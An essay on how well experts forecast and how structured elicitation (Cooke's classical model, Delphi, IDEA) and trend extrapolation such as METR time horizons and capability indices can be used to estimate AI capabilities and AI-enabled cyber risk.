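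If nobody corrects for overconfidence, the engineer's forecast may be more dangerous than the outsider's. Suppose both expect a new model to score 60, and the developer has promised to add safeguards at 70. The engineer's range of 54 to 66 implies only about a 0.3% chance that the model will reach 70, but given how far her guesses usually miss, the real chance is about 16%. The outsider's wider range implies about 9%, when his usual errors would justify 31%. Both ranges understate the chance, his by a factor of less than four and hers by a factor of about 50.

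Most people don't expect experts to have this problem. When McKenzie and colleagues described the task to another 136 students, the students guessed that 75% of the experts' ranges would contain the true value, and 48% of the novices'. They were nearly right about the novices but greatly overestimated the experts, including experts like themselves. This may be because anyone can see at once whether a range is narrow enough to be useful, but it may take years to find out whether a person's ranges are usually right.

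The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author suggest, more charitably, that people who give narrow ranges may be sacrificing some accuracy to be more informative, as they would in ordinary conversation. For example, a range of 1 million to 1 billion for the UK's population is correct but uninformative. This explanation could well be true, but it wouldn't make the narrow ranges any more reliable.

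### What happened when engineers gave ranges

In 1974, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled earth onto an embankment north of Boston until it collapsed. Before starting, they asked seven well-known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations, how much more earth would make it collapse. Each engineer gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007) describes them in detail.

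The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of additional fill. The seven best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, which Christian considers good, but none of the seven ranges contained the true figure. If the ranges had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128. They weren't independent, since one surprise about the embankment's soil could have thrown off all seven. But Christian says the estimates were spread about evenly on either side of the result, so the engineers didn't all make the same mistake. They disagreed by more than their ranges allowed for. Even when the engineers gave a minimum and a maximum, only three of the seven pairs contained the true figure.

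Twenty-six audience members at the workshop also made predictions, with much less time to prepare. Sixteen of their 50% ranges contained the answer, which is about what good calibration would produce. Christian doesn't know why they did better. The audience had come to a specialist workshop, so their result is poor evidence against the value of subject knowledge. It fits better with the idea that studying a particular case closely makes people overconfident about it, though a single embankment can't prove that.

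Engineers repeated the exercise in 1989 beside the Muar River in Malaysia. *Probabilistic Stability Analysis of an Embankment on Soft Clay*, by El-Ramly, Morgenstern and Cruden, describes how the highway authority invited thirty consultants to predict the height at which a trial embankment would fail, and gave them all the same detailed site data. The embankment failed at 4.7 metres above the ground. The predictions were widely scattered, so a client who hired only one of the consultants could have got a very poor answer, with no way of telling.

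Software engineers have a similar record when estimating their own work. *Better Sure than Safe*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, examined 195 activities in student software projects. For each activity, the students gave a range of working hours that they were 90% sure would contain the actual hours, but only 62% of the ranges did. The paper also reports ranges that were much too narrow in industrial projects.

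Professionals in several roles also estimated the hours for a project that had taken about 2,400. The developers, who knew most about writing code, were furthest off, with an average estimate of 660 hours, or 28% of the true figure. Project managers estimated 960, designers 1,260 and staff who dealt with customers 1,550. Jørgensen and colleagues concluded that a technical background had made people more confident without making their ranges any better. Developers may think mainly about the time it takes to write the program, while staff who deal with customers remember the meetings and changes of plan.

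### Specialists and well-read outsiders

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the largest test of specialists' forecasts. From the 1980s onwards, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Each person answered some questions inside their own field and some outside it.

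The specialists did no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, and simple statistical rules beat both. The outsiders were professionals who followed world affairs, and they clearly did better than a group of undergraduates who had read only short briefings. So a moderate amount of knowledge helped, but further specialisation added very little. It even did some harm to people who explained everything by one big idea. They did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, where they knew enough to find support for whatever they already believed.

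If Kahneman and Klein are right about why these experts did poorly, the result applies more to an engineer predicting what AI will be able to do in five years than to one predicting next month's test scores.

A second comparison, often cited as evidence against the value of inside access, combined its two groups' forecasts in different ways, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, 2022). In that comparison, superforecasters are said to have beaten intelligence analysts by 30%, although the analysts had access to classified information. The Good Judgment Project pooled its volunteers' probabilities with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%. The analysts' figure came from an internal prediction market, where staff traded on the outcomes, apparently not often.

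The method used to combine forecasts can noticeably affect their accuracy. Suppose many forecasters each give an event a 70% chance, and each has some evidence the others lack. Their combined evidence may justify a higher probability. If such events happen 85% of the time, a plain average of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.15. An algorithm that raises the forecast to 85% gets 0.13, a 15% improvement, even though no forecaster has learned anything new.

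Leech and Yagudin found that the two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets, even though the analysts had secret information. So at least part of the 30% came from the algorithm, and the comparison doesn't show that the volunteers were better forecasters than the analysts. Comparisons that use the same method for both groups are more informative. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, reported the median forecast for both superforecasters and domain experts.

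### Quizzes and professional work

A defender of experts could also object that many of these experiments don't resemble anybody's job, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study. A student at San Diego knows a lot about the university but never has to estimate what share of its students are local. The researchers also mention auditors who gave 98% ranges for the balances in financial statements, a task much closer to their normal work. The true figure fell within 93% of those ranges. But the auditors had detailed training in probability beforehand and a chance to revise their answers, so their good results may owe as much to the training as to their experience.

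Familiarity with a task doesn't always improve calibration. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study in which professionals and amateurs predicted exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The professionals' best guesses tended to be better, but when either group gave ranges they were 90% sure of, only 40% to 56% of those ranges contained the actual rate. *Insightful or wishful* (2010) reports on 481 American lawyers with cases awaiting trial, who each named a minimum goal for the case and the chance of achieving it. They were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Programmers can misjudge even work they have just finished. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers thought AI tools had sped them up, but the tools had slowed them down.

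Weather forecasters may do better than these professionals because they get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* points out that such feedback is rare in most of life. Even with it, improvement can be slow. When software professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks and learned the result after each one, 64% of their ranges were right on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten. An engineer could make 30 benchmark forecasts in a few weeks, but if the question comes up only once per model and her company releases a model every three months, 30 forecasts would take more than seven years.

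## The case that the procedure matters more than the person

Neither familiarity with a subject nor distance from it reliably identifies well-calibrated forecasters. Some researchers therefore care more about how experts are asked than about which experts are chosen. They favour structured expert judgement, in which several people answer the same fixed questions and their recorded answers are combined by a rule chosen in advance. Many of them would also test the experts first on questions with known answers.

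### Reputation and accuracy

One argument for testing experts is that reputation is a poor substitute. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) describes six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. The participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected each person, including themselves, to answer questions about their field.

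People agreed closely about who the leading experts were. The correlation between a person's own rating and the average rating from colleagues ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But the ratings were only weakly correlated with how accurately each person answered five to ten factual questions. Burgman and colleagues calculated this second correlation before and after a group discussion in each workshop, and none of the twelve results was statistically significant.

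Reputation may still be slightly informative. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a modest relationship would usually go undetected. In five of the six workshops, the more highly rated people did give somewhat more accurate final answers. The average correlation across all six, with larger workshops weighted more heavily, is about 0.18, which would mean that reputation accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. With a relationship that weak, a safety team would be unwise to let the most senior person in the room settle a question.

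*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age and type of employer made no clear difference to accuracy or calibration. But the 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't, so a person's record of work may still help predict their calibration.

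In each of Burgman's workshops, at least one person was consistently fairly accurate, but the ratings didn't reliably identify that person. In nearly every workshop, the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as the highest-rated member's first answers, or more accurate. An organiser could therefore ignore reputation and average everyone's answers, or try to find the accurate people by testing them.

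### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to test experts is the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Researchers have used it for subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

Experts answer the questions the organisers care about, along with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. If the question is what a new AI model will score on a test marked out of 100, she gives a score that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.

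Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, then over many seed questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. Cooke's method measures how far her results depart from this pattern:

statistic = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, *p* is the share that should have fallen there, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty bin contributes zero.

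Take an expert who answers ten seed questions and finds three true answers in the lowest bin, two in each middle bin and three in the highest. Each outer bin contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or about 0.54, and each middle bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or about −0.16. The four add up to 0.75, and multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of about 15. A colleague with a more even record does much better:

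| True answers in the four bins | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The p-value is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only approximate for as few as ten questions. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the first expert's record, because the true answer fell outside six of her ten 90% ranges. The colleague's record is about what a calibrated person would get.

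The p-value also depends on the number of questions. If the first expert answered 20 questions and missed in the same proportions, her p-value would fall from 0.002 to about 0.000001, even though her calibration hadn't changed. So organisers can compare experts by p-value only if the experts answered the same number of seed questions.

Cooke's method also rewards experts for being informative, which means giving narrow intervals. The organisers take a range wide enough to cover everyone's answers and compare each expert with someone who spreads probability evenly across it. Informativeness is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the bins, where *p* is the probability the expert gives a bin and *r* is the share of the range it covers. If the range is 0 to 100 for every seed question, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are typically 54, 60 and 66 has an informativeness of about 1.6.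 A colleague who typically gives 40, 60 and 80 has about 0.56.

An expert's weight is their p-value multiplied by their informativeness. The first expert's weight is about 0.003 and her colleague's is about 0.46, so he gets more than 99% of the total. Her ranges were less than a third as wide as his, which made her informativeness about three times his, but her p-value was hundreds of times lower. This weighting directly addresses the problem of experts who impress people with narrow ranges that often miss.

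Anyone whose p-value falls below a cutoff, such as 0.05, gets no weight. With this cutoff, experts can't expect to gain weight in the long run by stating ranges they don't believe. The organisers then take a weighted average of the remaining experts' probabilities on the questions they want answered.

### Does weighting by performance work?

Most experts do badly on the seed questions. In *Expert Elicitation* (2018), Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke found that 227 of 320 experts from 33 professional studies had p-values below 0.05. If all 320 had been well calibrated, about 16 would have. Organisations had chosen these experts for their knowledge of the subject, so this is strong evidence against taking specialists' ranges at face value.

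It is harder to show that giving more weight to the better scorers improves the combined answer. In an earlier paper, *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which gave performance weights an unfair advantage.

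Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still had the better overall score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. However, the overall score multiplies calibration by informativeness. The performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower.

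Someone who needs a precise estimate might accept that trade, but a safety team planning for the worst plausible outcome might prefer equal weights, because too narrow a range could leave that outcome out.

Critics doubt that there is much of an advantage. Robert Clemen, in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and used the others to predict it. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 21% of the time. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight in predicting that same question. Colson and Cooke's larger test suggests that he was at least partly right, though it also has a weakness, since a fifth of ten seed questions is only two.

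Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object more broadly in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because the expertise that matters is so hard to measure. An expert may be good at seed questions about last year's data and poor at the question the organisers need answered.

This is a serious problem for AI. Organisers can write seed questions about test scores fairly easily, but not about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Cooke's p-value also assumes that the seed questions are independent, but the pace of progress links most questions about AI. In the extreme case, if the pace of progress alone decided whether all ten scores were high or low, a perfectly calibrated expert would have a 5% chance of seeing all ten land above her ranges. That single surprise would push her p-value below one in a trillion,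 and she would lose her vote.

### The Delphi method

A procedure can also try to improve people's answers before combining them. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately, usually with reasons. The organisers send everyone a summary, and the experts can revise their answers in the next round. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, a senior person has less influence than in a meeting.

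Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early use of the Delphi method in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts took the point of view of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth round they ran from 167 to 360, but nobody has ever found out whether the later estimates were more accurate.

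The Delphi method seems to help on questions whose answers can be checked. Rowe and George Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with the average of people's separate answers. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, though, so they are weaker evidence that the method works for specialists facing a new danger.

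### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent version of Delphi. Experts look into a question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers, discuss them with a facilitator, and give a second private answer. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically. The experts don't need to agree, since the discussion is meant to help them clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and question their reasoning.

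Each question has four steps:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. What is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Cooke's method fixes the probability and asks experts for the range, but this one lets them choose a range and then say how sure they are of it. The organisers convert the answers to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 60 and is 60% sure that a score will fall between 50 and 70, her 80% range would be about 45 to 75, assuming her uncertainty follows a bell curve.

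In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the question format on specialists in public health and ecology. After conversion, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than those in most earlier research, and two of the three studies suggested that the fourth step helped.

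There is also some evidence that discussion helps. Burgman and colleagues used a similar procedure, and average accuracy improved in all six workshops. In one workshop, the improvement came largely from several of the most experienced people, who did much better once they had clarified the questions and heard other opinions. It's hard to tell how much the discussion itself contributed. In two workshops, half the participants saw the other answers without discussing them, and excluding them made no important difference to the results. Some of the improvement may have come from people with extreme answers moving towards the middle.

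These results came from questions with known answers, so the researchers could check whether changes of mind were improvements. Most uses of these methods on AI so far have lacked that check.

### Turning test scores into attack probabilities

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. It asks experts to estimate how many more companies will be hacked given a model's score on a set of hacking puzzles, because a government can't work this out from the score alone.

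*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small-scale study in which experts considered a criminal group attacking a large American company. The experts were told that professional forecasters had put the group's chance of creating working malware without AI at 25%. They then saw five puzzles of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

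The experts worked in two groups, and discussion helped at first. On the easiest puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after talking to colleagues. But the groups drifted towards different views of what the puzzles meant. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, so the same model would help only a little. By the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, five experts' estimates remained:

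| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The experts within each group moved closer to agreement, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. On the previous two puzzles, the gap had narrowed slightly. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have seen either three experts settle on nearly 60% or two settle on 33%, and either result would have looked reliable.

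The numbers are tiny, and the experts had only 15 minutes for each puzzle. SaferAI also left out two other experts who had misread the question. Several of the rest made different assumptions about, for example, how well the company defended itself or whether the model could solve a puzzle every time. Someone who reads "can solve" as "solved once" may give a much lower estimate than someone who reads it as "solves reliably", even if they agree about everything else.

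SaferAI set out a fuller, six-step version that December in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers choose a type of attack and break it into parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate these parts for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents. Then they choose tests of AI ability relevant to each part and ask experts how the estimates would change if a model could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates into a range for yearly damage.

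This lets people see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who differ about total damage may find they agree about everything except how many new criminals AI will attract. It also makes mistakes easier to spot. As a check, SaferAI showed a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and showed only that he could recognise deliberately falsified figures.

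The disadvantage is that errors multiply. If an analysis multiplies ten estimates that are each 20% too high, the result will be about six times too high.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack. Human experts estimated AI's effect on only one, ransomware attacks on small companies, because the work is slow. Each expert had to answer 50 four-step questions per round, one for each of ten parts of the attack at each of five levels of AI ability. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight types, SaferAI used a language model that played five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

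The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because estimates of damage, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so they agreed least about powerful models, which are the ones that safety decisions are most likely to depend on.

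Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. An expert who has the same information as her colleagues but disagrees with all of them might reasonably be less sure of herself. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts' ranges seemed to reflect how unusual their views were, while others' barely did. This doesn't test calibration, because the group's average could itself be wrong.

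Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. SaferAI noticed these because they broke an obvious pattern, but a mistaken estimate that rose smoothly with ability would have gone unnoticed. There were no seed questions to show whose answers deserved more weight, and the simulation weighted all nine experts equally.

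The language model's answers for the ransomware attack are another reason for caution. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were sometimes 70% lower. Once the simulation had combined the estimates, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and offer them mainly for other experts to criticise.

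### A Delphi study with 272 experts

A much larger study covered AI risks in general. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 people from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance or risk. They chose which of 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, then divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

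Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest average, 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

The interval of 17% to 26% shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, and it would shrink if more of them took part. It doesn't mean that the true risk probably lies in that range. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and note that their participants are not forecasters with a record of accuracy. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk, and rate the risks they specialise in, may also be more worried than other experts.

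The overall chance of a catastrophe also can't be calculated from the 18 figures alone, because it depends on how the risks are related. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all depended on the same few developments, it could be little more than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this, but they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

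For some questions, the study counted experts as agreeing only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. The experts often met this standard when judging who was most vulnerable to a risk or most responsible for dealing with it. The study set no such standard for the severity of harm, because experts gave probability distributions instead of single ratings. On severity, they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which again is the part that matters most for safety.

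In 2030, researchers will be able to check some of these forecasts, at least for risks with visible costs, such as fraud. Until then, the study is good evidence of what these experts worried about in 2025, but weak evidence of how likely the catastrophes are.

### Does agreement without scoring show anything?

Disagreement shows that someone is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. When one of SaferAI's groups averages 58% and the other 33%, at least one of them must be off by 12 points or more. Agreement doesn't show that anyone is right, because everyone can be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own checks, where two methods may agree and both be wrong.

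Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each expert's estimate typically misses by 20 points. If the errors are independent, the average of nine experts will typically miss by about 7 points and the average of 272 by about 1. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the experts have read the same papers and expect the same pace of progress, the average of nine will typically miss by about 15 points, and adding another 263 experts will reduce that by less than 1 point.

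There are good reasons to expect experts' errors about AI to be correlated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants said that useful estimates require knowledge of both a threat, such as biological weapons, and how AI is developing, and that few people have both. Because the field is so small, researchers keep consulting the same people. For example, three experts from SaferAI's first trial also co-authored its later report on cyberattacks.

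Language models simulating experts would be cheaper and easier to find than human experts, but they may have been trained on the same papers. Jackson and colleagues also point out that it is circular to use AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems. If several simulated experts are one model with different instructions, their agreement is even weaker evidence than agreement among colleagues.

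The workshop paper makes a more hopeful case for comparing several risk models built on different assumptions. It argues that confidence should increase when their results are similar, and that agreement about which safeguard would help most may matter more than the exact numbers. This is reasonable if the models really are different. If they all rely on the same experts' guesses about what a test score means, any mistake in those guesses will affect all of them, even if their calculations differ.

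Agreement has some value even without scoring. If people still agree after explaining their reasons to one another, they have probably understood the question in the same way, and the answer is unlikely to be one person's mistake. This matters because two experts in a small trial misread the question. But such agreement is evidence about the quality of the survey more than about the size of the danger.

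Nobody can check a whole model of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, so Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of it. For example, researchers could run an uplift trial with novice hackers and compare the result with the experts' estimate for the same step of an attack. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before such trials begin.

This would give the experts something like seed questions. If a group estimated that a model would raise novices' success rate from 25% to 60%, and the rate rose only to 35%, readers would have good reason to distrust the group's estimates for similar steps. The trial would not show how many criminals will try an attack or how much damage they will do, the quantities SaferAI's experts disagreed about most.

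## The case for relying on trends and tests instead of opinion

Combining people's estimates, however carefully, still produces an opinion. Some researchers think it is wrong to rely on opinion where they can measure progress and extend the trend. A developer can run the same tests on every new model, plot the scores against release dates and continue the line. The result doesn't depend on who is most senior, and anyone with the same data can check the arithmetic.

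Tetlock's study of political experts gives some support for relying on trends instead of opinion, because simple statistical rules predicted better than both the specialists and the well-read outsiders. Forecasters who extend a trend also take the outside view, since they start from how fast earlier models improved and set aside arguments that the next one will be different.

### METR's time horizon

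The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon, which *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains. Researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software. They run an AI model on the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. So a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, though the model may need only minutes.

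The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon after *t* months will be:

27 hours × 2^(*t*/3.6)

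The horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, which multiplies it by about ten. The best public models would therefore have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, which in turn depends on how far back the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three doubling times for three starting points. Applying each of them to the latest horizon gives very different projections:

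| Trend | Doubling time | Projected horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 98 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 186 hours |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 272 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 463 hours |

This problem has already caused one large forecasting error. In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Anyone who extended that trend from one hour would have expected about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the real figure. A doubling time of four months would have given 32 hours, which is much closer, but a forecaster who used it would have had to rely on the opinion that progress had sped up for good.

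People can also expect a trend to slow sooner than it does. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, might have done better to trust her trend line for longer. In January 2026, she calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, and thought 15 to 40 hours was plausible. METR soon estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of a model released ten weeks earlier. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But in November METR reported a horizon of 27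 hours, which is close to her original forecast, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks. The Opus 4.6 estimate was weak evidence of a change in the trend, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Large errors in the time horizons matter less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error changes when the trend reaches any given level by only about four months.

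A more awkward problem is that multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may be due more to the scale than to improvements in the models.

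### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's slope test

Time horizons cover one family of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and in the standard form of the method the expected score depends on the gap between them:

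expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one point better scores 73%. The same one-point improvement raises the score much less when a model is already far above the benchmark's difficulty, from 95% at three points above to 98% at four.

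Anthropic built its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks, and used it to check whether progress was speeding up. The company plots the scores of models that set a new high against their dates, picks an earlier model as a breakpoint, and fits one straight line before it and another after. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If scores rose by one point a month before the breakpoint and 2.5 points a month after it, the ratio would be 2.5. The test matters because one of Anthropic's capability thresholds is reached if AI doing the research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

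For Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The same scores showed progress either not quite doubling or more than quadrupling, depending only on the choice of breakpoint.

Anthropic was even more uncertain about which benchmarks to include, and acknowledged that another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The choice of benchmarks can also change which model ranks higher. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's public index by 166 to 164 overall, but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and warned that other abilities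 may not have sped up as much.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a deeper objection to any slope test. It argues that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better but not by how much. If that is right, a slope ratio of 2 doesn't mean that capabilities are improving twice as fast, because nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale is worth the same as a point lower down. The index still seems worth considering, since a sharp bend in a line that had been steady for years needs explaining. But the objection is a good reason not to treat ratios of 1.9 and 2.1 as being on opposite sides of a real boundary.

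The slope also can't show why progress sped up. To find out, Anthropic interviewed its own researchers who had made the advances, and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. The company called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to share.

By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and unreleased models, had changed the picture. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its main findings as being that Anthropic's index had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range for that speed-up, about 1.3 to 3 times. dprkay (2026),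 in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fit the published scores quite well.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders largely can't check it. The ability to check is supposed to be an advantage of measurement over opinion.

### Tests on real work

A developer can avoid some of these problems by counting how often its models succeed at real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers research tasks that staff gave to AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that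 serves models to users.

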